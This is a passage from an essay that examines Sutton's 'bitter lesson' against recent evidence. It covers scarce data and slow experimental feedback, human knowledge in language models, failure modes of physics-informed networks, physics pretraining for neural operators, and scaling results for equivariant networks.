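The compute figures for the transformers are estimates for a chip that suits NFNets particularly well. Even so, a small difference in either direction would not amount to a general method far outperforming a structured one. Combining the two designs also worked at this scale. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 90.88% accuracy for a network with both convolution and attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating patches. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that modernised convolutional networks matched or beat similarly sized Swin transformers after large-scale training, though Swin transformers also have some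 locality built in.

Smith and colleagues say their results reinforce the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered more than design. The best earlier NFNet trained without extra data had reached only 86.8%. The improvement supports the premise that general learning turns scale into better results, but not the premise that built-in knowledge eventually obstructs progress, since convolution did no visible harm. Neither kind of network is interpretable, so the comparison tests only whether models with correct built-in structure keep up as data and compute grow.

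### When data and feedback are the limit

More computation helps only if there is enough data to learn from. *Bitter Lessons in Chemistry* (2023) estimates that experimental datasets in chemistry rarely exceed 100,000 data points, whereas the language model GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Robots can speed up experiments, but a gap of that size is hard to close. A field like this may stay short of data for a long time, and while it does, a true constraint remains useful however cheap computation becomes.

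The same essay includes a reply on Sutton's behalf, that computation can produce data. Chemists can calculate the properties of molecules from quantum mechanics, and cheaper computing lets them run many more of these calculations. In 2023 simulated datasets typically had 10 million data points or fewer. By 2025 the collection that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh took their training data from covered 100 million molecules. But this works only where people already know the equations well enough to simulate the problem, so human knowledge enters through the simulator instead of the model's structure.

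Rozanov and colleagues point to a different bottleneck, the time a system must wait to learn whether its answer was right. They call this the feedback information loop. The loop takes less than a second in Go and in mathematics systems such as AlphaProof, which trained on about 80 million formal problems. A chemical synthesis can take from an hour to several weeks. A million one-hour checks, run one after another, would take 114 years.

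They put the argument in a formula. If a system has total time B, waits time τ for each check and runs k checks in parallel, it can test M = kB/τ candidate answers. If each candidate has probability p of being good enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose one answer in a thousand is good enough, and a laboratory has a week to find one. If it checks answers one at a time and each check takes an hour, it can test 168 answers and has a 15% chance of success. If expert knowledge raises the share of good answers among those it tests to one in a hundred, the chance rises to 82%. If each check took a second, the laboratory could test about 600,000 answers and would almost certainly succeed either way, so the expert knowledge would only save time.

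The formula also shows that paying to run checks in parallel can relax the limit. With a thousand running at once, a million one-hour checks take 42 days instead of 114 years. A learned simulator could also replace some of the real checks, although Rozanov and colleagues object that simulators need their own training data and never match reality exactly. So the premise that usable computation keeps growing is reasonable for games, text and mathematics, but much less secure where each new fact requires a slow or expensive experiment.

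### Human knowledge inside general models

Rogers questions whether language models fit Sutton's story at all, even though they owe so much to scale that they look like the clearest success of general learning. She separates a "hard" reading of his essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She thinks few language researchers believe the hard reading, and she asks whose knowledge the soft reading refers to.

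Sutton writes about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. Rogers calls this a loophole, because it leaves out the knowledge in the training data. A program can generate its own chess games, choose which positions to learn from and rely on every result equally. But people had to write the text that language models learn from, developers must use what exists, and its quality depends on the writers' incentives. Rogers thinks text from another language model has the same problem, since that model also learned from people. She concludes that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge while reducing researchers' control over it. She also notes that developers now select training data to do well on particular benchmarks, and compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand.

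In a 2025 podcast that Rogers quotes, Sutton expressed a similar doubt. He called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge. He wondered whether systems that learn from experience would eventually overtake them. *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* replies that learning everything from scratch would take an enormous amount of computation, which imitating people avoids. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) makes the broader philosophical claim that machine learning can't draw any inference without some conceptual or theoretical resources.

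Rogers limits her conclusion to problems where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to represent, rather than physics or abstract logic alone. Her conclusion applies to questions about history or customs, for example, but much less to formal mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm results that no person has written down.

Even for language, Rogers's argument does little to support interpretable design. She shows that general models depend on human knowledge, but a defender of Sutton can accept this and point out that language models learned that knowledge from data, with no grammar or dictionary built in. The speech recognition methods that lost used knowledge that designers had fixed in advance. Rogers does not show that building human knowledge into a model's structure works as well as supplying it in the training data.

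### Do the early gains level off?

Some built-in structure behaves as Sutton describes. Tay and colleagues compared several language model designs, including one based on lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby words. At the smallest size, its loss was 2.50, almost level with the standard transformer's 2.47. When it roughly tripled in size, from 741 million to 2.3 billion parameters, its loss only fell from 1.76 to 1.75, while the transformer's fell from 1.61 to 1.49 between its two largest sizes. A plausible explanation is that locality is a fairly safe assumption for images but not for text, where a word can depend on something many sentences earlier. If so, the design levelled off because its assumption was partly false, not simply because people had chosen it.

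A true constraint can give a model a lead that grows with compute. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular experiments, networks with more rotational symmetry built in had better scaling exponents. Sutton's defenders can answer that AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures very well without such symmetry. Both can be true, since a model can perform well and still need more compute than a structured alternative would.

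Rozanov and colleagues tested whether expert knowledge helps a language model write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics chips. They used 100 problems from the KernelBench benchmark, where checking each attempt takes minutes. In the baseline method, the model writes a kernel, receives the results of running it, and revises. The structured method divides success into five stages: the kernel must compile, run, give correct results, run faster than the standard implementation, and run twice as fast as that implementation. When an attempt fails, the model receives advice written for the stage at which it failed, and everything else is the same as in the baseline.

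Across six models from 2025, the advice raised the share of kernels that compiled by 10 to 31 percentage points and the share that gave correct results by 5 to 12 points. It had little effect on speed. Rozanov and colleagues then repeated the test with two models that had extra training on code.

| Model | Correct without advice | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 23% |
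| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 18% | 20% |

The two Qwen models have the same size and basic design, but the expert advice raised the general model's score by 10 points and the coding model's by only 1. The coding model without advice also did much better than the general model with it. Rozanov and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit shrinks as training data grows. This fits Sutskever's description of many such methods as extra training data in disguise, and supports Sutton's claim about early gains more than it challenges it.

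The experiment doesn't settle whether slow feedback makes human knowledge more valuable, because it used a single task and didn't vary the waiting time. It also didn't measure a scaling exponent. The knowledge was in the prompts, which guide a model without restricting what it can express, so the results provide little evidence about constraints within a model's architecture.

Other researchers have tried to predict which built-in structure will last. Yan summarises a reply to Sutton in which Felix Hill advised against building in the most common pattern in a task, because a general model will learn it easily. Structure that helps a model search or learn is more likely to last. The optical-flow example fits this advice because borrowed training replaced the built-in patch comparison but not the repeated refinement. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that Goyal and Bengio expect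 built-in structure to remain necessary for reliable performance on out-of-distribution cases.

A third possibility is that useful structure exists but people don't need to find it themselves. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with small transformers and replaced their standard activation functions, the fixed curves a network applies to the numbers passing through it. They let training shape two new curves on one dataset, froze them, and trained fresh models with them. Only 128 numbers carried over, yet the new models did better than the standard ones on all seven datasets of text, code and mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code, so each domain seems to favour a somewhat different design.

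The study covered more than 6,000 models, but none had more than 120 million parameters, so the gains might not hold at larger sizes. If they do, they would be evidence against relying on one general-purpose architecture, but consistent with Sutton's advice to build in methods that discover structure. They would not make the models interpretable, because although anyone can plot the learned curves, the plots explain very little about why a model predicts a particular word.

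### Is readable structure knowledge about the problem?

Sutton argues against "building in how we think we think", and some readable models do that. Stockfish's old evaluation encoded what experts believed about chess. The bird classifier's concept layer is built on the assumption that its list of concepts is complete. When such beliefs are wrong, the model's error can't fall below a certain floor, however much data and compute it gets, and more general methods will probably overtake it, as they did in Sutton's examples.

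Weight sparsity leaves a person fewer connections to trace, but it doesn't build in a theory of grammar or of any subject the text might discuss. Training still decides which connections to keep and what they do. Convolution, by contrast, encodes knowledge about images without making a network readable. Evidence that hand-built knowledge falls behind therefore doesn't by itself show that readable models do.

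A defender of Sutton has two replies. The first is that a restriction puts a model at a disadvantage even if it builds in no assumption about the problem. Sparse language models need extra computation, which counts against them in a comparison at equal compute. This is a serious practical objection, but the disadvantage is a different kind of failure from the one in Sutton's history. If the sparse model needs a fixed multiple of the compute, it stays behind by a constant factor and does not level off.

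Sutton describes the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and the outside world as endlessly so. If he is right, an accurate model of language or vision must be complex too, and requiring that a person can read it assumes that the problem has a simple description. That assumption is a bad one if readable means simulatable, since nobody can work through billions of steps by hand. It is less clearly bad if readable means decomposable, because a decomposable model can gain parts as data and compute grow, provided that each part keeps a meaning a person can check. A model that learns its own readable parts also avoids the limit on Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, which could grow only as fast as experts could write and tune each concept.

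## Physical laws as a training penalty

The concepts in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation were only roughly right, so a network that learned its own evaluation could improve on them. The equations for heat, waves and flowing fluids are much closer to exact, so a constraint based on one of them should exclude few or no correct answers. That makes physical laws a good place to look for built-in knowledge that stays useful as data grow.

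The best-known method adds a physics-informed loss, as in the metal rod example. The equation influences training but is not part of the network.

### One equation, step by step

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at a constant speed, like a band of dye in a steady stream:

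∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u is the height of the pattern at place x and time t, and β is the speed. The first term is the rate of change at a fixed place, and the second is the speed times the slope in space. The pattern starts as a sine wave, and the stream is a loop, so x = 0 and x = 2π are the same place. The exact solution is sin(x − βt), the same wave shifted by βt.

A physics-informed network takes x and t as inputs and returns an estimate û. Software can calculate the network's slopes in x and t, so training needs no solved examples. It minimises a sum of three penalties:

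loss = initial misfit + λ · (mean squared residual) + boundary misfit

The initial misfit is the average of (û − sin x)² at time zero. The residual, ∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x, is the amount by which the estimate violates the equation. Training evaluates it at chosen places and times called collocation points. The boundary misfit is the average of (û(0,t) − û(2π,t))², which is zero if the two ends of the loop agree. The designer chooses the weight λ.

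Suppose β is 30, λ is 1 and time runs from 0 to 1. We can work out the loss of a few candidate answers by hand, averaging over all positions and times. The last column gives the typical size of the error divided by the typical size of the true solution.

| Candidate | Initial misfit | Mean squared residual | Loss | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x − 30t), the exact solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
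| sin(x − 29t), slightly too slow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Zero everywhere | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| sin x, not moving | 0 | 450 | 450 | 144% |

The penalty is correct in that only the exact solution has a loss of zero, but the loss is a poor measure of how close other candidates are to that solution. A wave that is 3% too slow has the same loss as a flat line, because the flat line satisfies the convection equation perfectly and violates only the starting condition.

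### Why a true law can be hard to learn

Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that ordinary training worked only at low speeds. The relative error was 75% at β = 20, 90% at β = 30 and 96% at β = 40. When they plotted the loss around the trained networks, the surface became more irregular as β rose and as they gave the equation more weight. Reducing the weight made the surface smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation.

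The network itself was large enough to fit the solutions. Training it first at a low speed and then raising β in steps, reusing the weights each time, reduced the errors at the same three speeds to 1%, 2% and 5%. A second remedy was to solve one short stretch of time after another, using each result as the starting condition for the next. On an equation that combines spreading with growth, this reduced errors from 51–96% to 1–3%.

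Researchers still disagree about the cause of these failures. Krishnapriyan and colleagues thought training got stuck in a poor local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blamed rounding. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, and training stops when improvements become too small to detect at that precision. Xu, Liu and colleagues tried 2,000 random starting points on the convection equation, and every run failed. They then continued training a failed network with 64-bit numbers. The loss fell only slightly, but the error fell steeply, so no barrier separated the failed network from the solution.

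Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that failed networks satisfy the equation at the collocation points but violate it between them. In the convection example, a function could match the sine wave at time zero and drop to zero before the next row of points. It would have almost no loss despite being wrong nearly everywhere. They found this pattern when they plotted the residual of failed networks. On the wave equation, 64-bit training succeeded with 10,201 collocation points but failed with 144. It succeeded with the same 144 points when they added a penalty on the slope of the residual, which kept the network from satisfying the equation only at isolated points.

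Neither account explains all the evidence. Rounding alone does not explain why removing points brings the failure back, and overfitting alone does not explain why a failed network recovered when only the precision changed. Andersen and Matsubara accept that some equations have a separate optimisation problem that higher precision fixes. *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the separate penalties often pull the weights in conflicting directions. Across more than 60 set-ups, no single remedy worked best.

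On harder equations, several remedies can fail even when combined. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) modelled ultrasound at 475 kHz in molten metal, giving each network the equation and 136 known values of the solution. Five established designs generally failed, even with 64-bit numbers and a better optimiser. A shallow network built from polynomials reached an error of around 1%. For the higher vibrations of a beam, even that network needed both 64-bit numbers and the better optimiser.

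Physics-informed losses penalize violations of a physical law but don't make them impossible, so training may not find solutions that satisfy the law. The efficiency gains that theory predicts for constraints a model cannot violate, such as a symmetry built into its architecture, therefore don't automatically apply to these losses.

Physics-informed networks also compete with numerical methods that divide space and time into small steps, which engineers have used to solve such equations for decades. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) write in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* that the networks are orders of magnitude slower than these methods at solving a fully specified equation. The networks have had some success at inverse problems, such as inferring an unknown property of a material from measurements, but apparently have not outperformed the alternatives.

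### From one solution to many

The network in the convection example solves one instance of the equation. If the wave starts with a different shape, the network needs retraining. A neural operator instead learns the rule that turns any starting shape into its solution (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*). For convection, the rule is simply to shift the shape by βt. Once an operator has learned such a rule, it solves each new case in a single pass through the network.

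The most widely used design is the Fourier neural operator, which Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) describe in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*. Each layer splits its input into waves of different frequencies, multiplies the lower-frequency waves by learned numbers, and adds the results back together. This suits many physical problems, such as the convection equation, whose exact solution comes from multiplying each wave by a number that depends on its frequency.

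Designers can train an operator on inputs paired with solutions from a conventional solver, or on inputs alone by penalising its predictions for how far they are from satisfying the governing equation. Li and colleagues combined the two, using coarse-grid solutions as labels and applying the penalty on a finer grid. On two kinds of fluid flow, the relative error was on average 7% lower than with labels alone.

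Researchers can use operators to test whether a known law still helps as labelled data grow, because an operator can learn from anywhere between ten and ten thousand solved cases. A single-instance network has no labelled dataset to enlarge.

### Learning from the law first and the labels second

Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators*, tested this on the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which fast parts of a wave catch up with slow parts and form steep fronts. They first trained a Fourier neural operator on up to 50,000 unlabelled starting shapes, using only a physics-informed loss. They then dropped that loss and trained the same network on labelled cases. The baseline had the same architecture and the same training on labelled cases, but started from random weights.

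They compared this with five ways of using the law and the labels together. Two added the losses with fixed weights, two rescaled the losses to similar sizes first, and one shifted gradually from the law to the labels. None of the five had a lower average error than training on labels alone. The table gives the relative error for the gradual scheme and the main comparison.

| Labelled cases | Labels alone | Gradual shift from law to labels | Law first, then labels |
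|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1317 | 0.1382 | 0.0452 |
| 10,000 | 0.0480 | 0.0528 | 0.0224 |

Learning from the law first cut the error by 66% with 1,000 labelled cases and by 53% with 10,000, so the advantage shrank from a factor of 2.9 to a factor of 2.1.

If both errors follow power laws, these results give exponents of 0.44 for labels alone and 0.30 for the law first, and the two curves would cross at about 3 million labelled cases. But this estimate is very sensitive to noise in the results. Zhang and Liang ran each experiment with three random seeds, and moving both errors at 10,000 cases by one standard deviation shifts the crossover to about 50,000 cases in one direction and beyond any dataset that anyone could collect in the other.

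The comparison holds the number of labels equal, but pretraining uses extra compute. In the largest Burgers run, pretraining on 50,000 unlabelled shapes added 40% to the training time. Pretraining on 10,000 added only 8%, and the final error was 0.0307, still well below the 0.0480 from training on labels alone.

After training on the physical law alone, the network's error was 0.1182, more than twice that of a network trained on 10,000 labels. The version of the network that predicted best at this stage was not the one that did best after further training. Pretraining on the boundary conditions alone failed, with a final error of 0.9999. A likely reason is that a network can satisfy the Burgers boundary conditions by returning the same constant for every input, and later training could not correct this.

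Zhang and Liang also tried using physics to choose which cases to label. A large residual was a fairly good sign that the network's prediction was wrong, but choosing cases with the help of residuals gave no better results than choosing them at random.

Results on other problems varied. The Fourier operator's error fell by 63% on the convection equation, although the baseline's error there differed widely between runs. It fell by only 10% on both two-dimensional fluid flow and flow through porous rock. On a two-dimensional reaction–diffusion problem, the reductions were 5%, 7%, 10% and 1% as the number of labelled cases rose from 200 to 900, so the benefit grew at first and then almost disappeared at the largest size. The benefit also depended on the network as well as the law. On the Burgers equation, error fell by 12% and 13% for two other operator designs, compared with 53% for the Fourier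 operator.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Zhang and Liang prove a theorem that explains why the benefit can last. The theorem covers a simplified model whose output is a linear function of its weights. In this model, the error in the weights splits into separate directions, each a combination of weights that change together. Labelled cases determine some directions well and others poorly or not at all. For instance, if every labelled case starts with a smooth shape, the labels may provide little information about how the model should treat a jagged one.

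Let e be the initial error in one direction. Physics pretraining moves it towards β, the error that the law itself would lead to in that direction (here β is no longer a speed), and c is the fraction of the original gap that remains. The reduction in the final squared error is

α · [e² − (c·e + (1 − c)·β)²]

added up over all directions. The weight α measures how much an error in that direction still matters after training on labels. If the labels determine the direction well, α is close to zero and pretraining makes little difference. If they leave it undetermined, α stays large however long the training lasts.

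Suppose the error starts at 1 in each of two directions, and pretraining on an exact law (β = 0) reduces both errors to 0.2. Training on labels then reduces the first error to a hundredth of its value and leaves the second unchanged. The total squared error is about 0.04, compared with 1.00 without pretraining. Almost all the improvement comes from the second direction.

The advantage tends to shrink as labelled cases are added, because they help determine more directions. It persists as long as some directions that matter for the test remain undetermined. The theorem also predicts larger gains on out-of-distribution cases that depend on those directions. In two-dimensional fluid flow, pretraining cut the error by 12% to 14% on unfamiliar inputs and by 10% on familiar ones. This fits the prediction, but the difference is small.

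An exact law can't make the expected error worse in this model, but an approximate law can. If the law leads to an error of 0.5 in the second direction, the squared error there falls from 1 to 0.25, but an error of 1.5 raises it to 2.25, and the labels cannot correct it. Zhang and Liang did not see this harm in their main comparisons, which used simplified equations for compressible gas and for air flowing around a wing. The average error fell in both cases for all three operator designs, although for two of them it fell by less than 2% on compressible gas.

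The same theory gives one reason to train on the law and the labels in separate stages. Training on both losses at once produces a compromise, so an imperfect law keeps pulling the model away from correct labels. If the model trains on the law first, training on the labels can later correct the law's errors wherever the labels contain enough information. This may not fully explain why the joint schemes failed on the Burgers equation, where the law was exact apart from numerical error in calculating the slopes. Conflict between the losses during training could also be responsible, and other joint schemes might do better.

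### Weak baselines

McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers that compared the speed of machine learning and a standard numerical method in solving equations related to fluids. Of the 76 papers that claimed machine learning outperformed the standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. The review excluded physics-informed networks from this count because standard methods were already known to beat them.

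Some papers compared a fast, rough network with a slow, highly accurate solver. But a solver also runs faster at lower accuracy, so a fair test has to compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time. Other papers chose a solver that was inefficient for the equation. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In nine, the stronger solver was at least a hundred times faster than the original one, and in seven it outperformed the neural network.

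These findings affect the practical value of Zhang and Liang's main result but don't directly undermine it, because it compares a network with the same network trained differently, not with a solver. With physics pretraining, 200 labelled Burgers cases gave a lower error than 2,000 without it, a saving of 1,800 solver runs. If pretraining takes 757 seconds, as it did in the largest Burgers run, it saves time overall only when each solver run takes more than about 0.4 seconds, ignoring the time saved by training on fewer labels. A much faster solver could therefore remove the advantage on a simple equation. For a three-dimensional simulation that takes hours, saving even a few runs would easily make up for the pretraining time.

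Comparisons can also be unfair to neural networks. Duruisseaux and colleagues argue that many poor results for Fourier neural operators come from badly chosen settings, such as keeping too few or too many frequencies. Their complaint is reasonable, but it does not justify claiming superiority from beating a weak solver. Both sides of a comparison need careful tuning, including the label-only networks against which physics pretraining looks good.

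### Pretrained models of many equations

Sutton's advice suggests instead training one large network on solutions of many equations and letting it learn what they have in common. Developers can then fine-tune this pretrained model, training it further on a small dataset for the problem they care about. If this works well enough, developers don't need to write down the law for each new problem.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such designs on eight equations. For each of the 40 combinations, it compared a pretrained model with one of the same design and size that started from random weights. Pretraining made the results worse in 37.5% of combinations, which is called negative transfer, and increased the error by 2.3% on average. It reduced the error of one model, Poseidon, by 38% on one equation but tripled it on another.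 The second equation was the easiest in the benchmark for most models, so a large percentage increase in error there can be small in absolute terms.

Larger pretrained models often did better, but not reliably. The largest of the three sizes was best in 23 of the 40 combinations, and error fell with each increase in size in only 18. Training on more complex examples lowered the average error on familiar conditions from 0.240 to 0.224. When the time between frames was outside the range seen in training, the error was still 0.424.

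The benchmark shows that pretraining on many equations has not yet made built-in physical laws redundant. It doesn't show that building in a law would have worked better, because none of the five was physics-informed. These models are also still small, and bigger ones might transfer more consistently. Poseidon's largest version has 629 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's 70 billion.

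*Physics-Informed Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for Partial Differential Equations* (Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The team fine-tuned a 21-million-parameter version of Poseidon on the Poisson equation, which can describe the steady temperature of a plate with cold edges and heated patches. One version learned from labelled solutions, another from the equation alone, and a hybrid from both. With one labelled case, the hybrid performed about as well as the label-trained version did with 32.

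They also trained Fourier neural operators from scratch. The operator trained on the equation was more accurate with small datasets, but the one trained on labels became more accurate at about 128 cases. The equation-trained operator saw only the inputs, not the solutions, so this crossover shows when labels become more useful than the physical law, not when adding the law to labels stops helping. Zhang and Liang's comparison comes closer to testing that, and there the law still helped with 10,000 labelled cases.

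The hybrid's strongest results came on unfamiliar heating patterns, such as stripes and spirals, but its training included unlabelled patterns of the same kinds as those in the test, which the label-trained model never saw. Using a known equation to learn from unlabelled inputs is a practical advantage, but the results are weaker evidence that the hybrid could handle patterns nobody had anticipated.

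A physical law can also enter through the training data. *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) describes a system that solves simple equations with random settings while the network trains, so developers don't need a stored set of compute-heavy simulations. The network first learns to reconstruct these solutions and is then fine-tuned on the real task. The gains were clearest when data for that task were scarce.

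### What a person can check

With 2,048 labelled cases, Medvedev and colleagues' label-trained models had substantially lower error than the physics-trained ones, but their predictions violated the Poisson equation more. A prediction can have a small error in temperature but a larger error in how sharply the temperature curves, which is what the equation constrains. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs more accurate temperatures or a solution that satisfies the equation more closely.

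Medvedev and colleagues call their method physically interpretable, but as with the metal rod, a person can read only the penalty, not the network. In Zhang and Liang's method, the equation isn't part of the final stage of training. A known law does let a person check a prediction without knowing the right answer, by calculating the residual. This check works on the output of any model, including one trained only on labels.

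A small residual is good evidence of accuracy only when measured at new points, since Andersen and Matsubara's failed networks had small residuals at their training points. Even then, the guarantee can be weak. For the Burgers equation, Zhang and Liang prove that if a prediction starts from the correct shape, its squared error at time t is at most e^((2M+1)t) times the squared residual accumulated up to then, where M depends on how steep the true and predicted solutions are. With M = 2 and t = 1, the multiplier is about 150, so a small enough residual still guarantees a fairly accurate answer. With M = 10, it is over a billion, and the guarantee is practically useless for the steep fronts that make the equation difficult.

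## Symmetries built into the architecture

An equivariant network cannot break its constraint, while a network trained with a physics-informed loss can. Comparing an equivariant network with an ordinary one is therefore a more direct test of whether a true constraint stays useful as data and compute grow.

It tests only structure that is true of the data, not structure that helps people understand the network. As with the galaxy classifiers, users who know the symmetry still know almost nothing about how the network reaches its output.

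### How an equivariant layer works

Most neural networks for molecules use message passing, which repeatedly updates each atom's description using numbers computed from its neighbours within a set distance. In an unconstrained network, these numbers can depend on the neighbours' coordinates in any way. Rotating the molecule may then change the size of the predicted forces, when physically only their direction should change.

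An equivariant layer restricts how the coordinates enter. One simple design calculates a weight for each neighbour from its distance alone, multiplies the arrow pointing to that neighbour by the weight, and adds up the arrows. Suppose an atom has neighbours at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the layer has learned a weight of 3 for distance 1 and 0.5 for distance 2. The result is

3·(1, 0, 0) + 0.5·(0, 2, 0) = (3, 1, 0)

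A quarter turn moves the neighbours to (0, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). Their distances stay the same, so their weights do too, and the layer returns (−1, 3, 0), which is the first result rotated by the same quarter turn. The match doesn't depend on the weights being 3 and 0.5, so training cannot break it.

Every other operation in the network has to preserve the symmetry. Ordinary networks often replace negative numbers with zero. Doing this to coordinates would change (−1, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 0) but leave (3, 1, 0) unchanged, so the two arrows would no longer be rotations of each other. Designers have to use operations compatible with rotation, such as taking lengths and angles or adding arrows.

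Arrows also lose information. The arrows to two identical neighbours on opposite sides of an atom cancel out, as if the atom had no neighbours. Some networks therefore use higher-order features. A feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 numbers, so a plain quantity such as a distance has one, an arrow has three, and a pattern that can record that the neighbours lie along a line has five. Including every order up to 4 takes 25 numbers where an ordinary network would store one. Multiplying these features correctly takes many extra operations. eSEN, a leading equivariant network for molecules, reduces the work by first rotating each pair of atoms to a standard direction, which makes most of the terms zero.

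### Half the loss on colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes of three to ten solid objects falling and colliding. Each network received the objects' surfaces at two moments, divided into triangles, and had to predict the objects' positions at a third moment. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct positions rotate in the same way.

Both networks were transformers. The equivariant one, called GATr, stores geometry in blocks of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and rotations. Brehmer and colleagues kept the two designs as similar as they could. Both networks treated the triangles as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole, so even the baseline had some correct structure built in. The main difference was that only GATr was also built to be equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections.

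They trained both at budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and fitted the lowest loss each could reach with compute C:

baseline: 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

According to these curves, the baseline's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The baseline needs about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant network's loss at 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

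The networks saw each example only once, so scarce data cannot explain this lead. In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training tokens, here triangles, from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant network's lead grew as data got scarcer. Data augmentation, which trains the baseline on transformed copies of the examples, closed this gap when training made thousands of passes over a small dataset. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

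Augmentation could replace the built-in symmetry when data were scarce, but the symmetry's advantage at equal compute remained when data were plentiful, which is nearly the opposite of the common view.

The two networks also used extra compute differently. With ten times the budget, the best baseline had twice as many parameters and trained on five times as many tokens, while the best equivariant network had nearly five times as many parameters and trained on twice as many tokens. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that GATr's geometric blocks can describe free flight and gravity with very few parameters, but that collisions require a lot more ordinary computation. If so, the built-in geometry helps most with the part of the problem that small models solve first, and its lead over the baseline could shrink as collisions become most of the remaining error.

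### A crossover at 10²⁷ FLOPs

The baseline has the slightly better exponent, so the fitted curves eventually meet. Setting them equal gives

C^(0.268 − 0.236) = 1.03/0.14 ≈ 7.36

C ≈ 7.36^(1/0.032) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷

That is about 120 million times the largest budget in the experiment and about a hundred times the 10²⁵ FLOPs that Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of 2024.

The forecast means very little because the exponents are too uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.213 to 0.284 for the baseline and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant network, so the gap could be anywhere from 0.072 in the baseline's favour to 0.054 in the equivariant network's favour.

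A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the middle of the tested range, at about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the fitted losses differ by a factor of two. Keeping that factor fixed and changing only the gap between the exponents gives these crossovers:

| Baseline's exponent minus equivariant exponent | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 0.072 | 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| 0.032 (the fitted values) | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOPs |
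| 0.010 | about 10⁴⁸ FLOPs |
| Zero or negative | Never |

The experiment is good evidence for a roughly constant advantage across a thousandfold range of compute, but it can't show whether that advantage ever ends.

The FLOP counts also leave out how efficiently the hardware runs each network. GATr performs about 61 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for the baseline, and splits them into many small steps that leave the processor partly idle. Brehmer and colleagues report that training times could differ up to tenfold between models with equal FLOP counts. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a twelvefold reduction in compute.

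### Better exponents on molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a much larger effect in networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Chemists use these networks, called interatomic potentials, to simulate how molecules move because they run far faster than the quantum-mechanical calculations they are trained on. Each network made one pass through a training set of 34 million molecules.

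The study compared an unconstrained message-passing network with three networks that have rotational symmetry built in. EGNN uses vectors, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN uses higher-order features. The table's last two columns follow from the fitted exponents.

| Network | Compute exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
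|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 28% | 130 times |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 33% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 44% | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 60% | 5.6 times |

The order was the same with compute measured in hours of training on identical hardware. A similar gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN appeared on a more varied set of 4 million structures, which included metal complexes and pieces of biological molecules.

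Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry matters more at larger scales. The exponents alone don't quite establish this, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation exactly. They differ in how much geometric detail they can pass between atoms. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the highest order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4, its exponent improved even though its symmetry stayed the same. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, reproduce a similar earlier result. In simulations of water, the NequIP network's error fell faster with data when it used vectors or higher-order features than when it used only scalars, though both versions were symmetric. So part of the improvement probably comes from richer geometric features, which symmetric designs make possible but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee.

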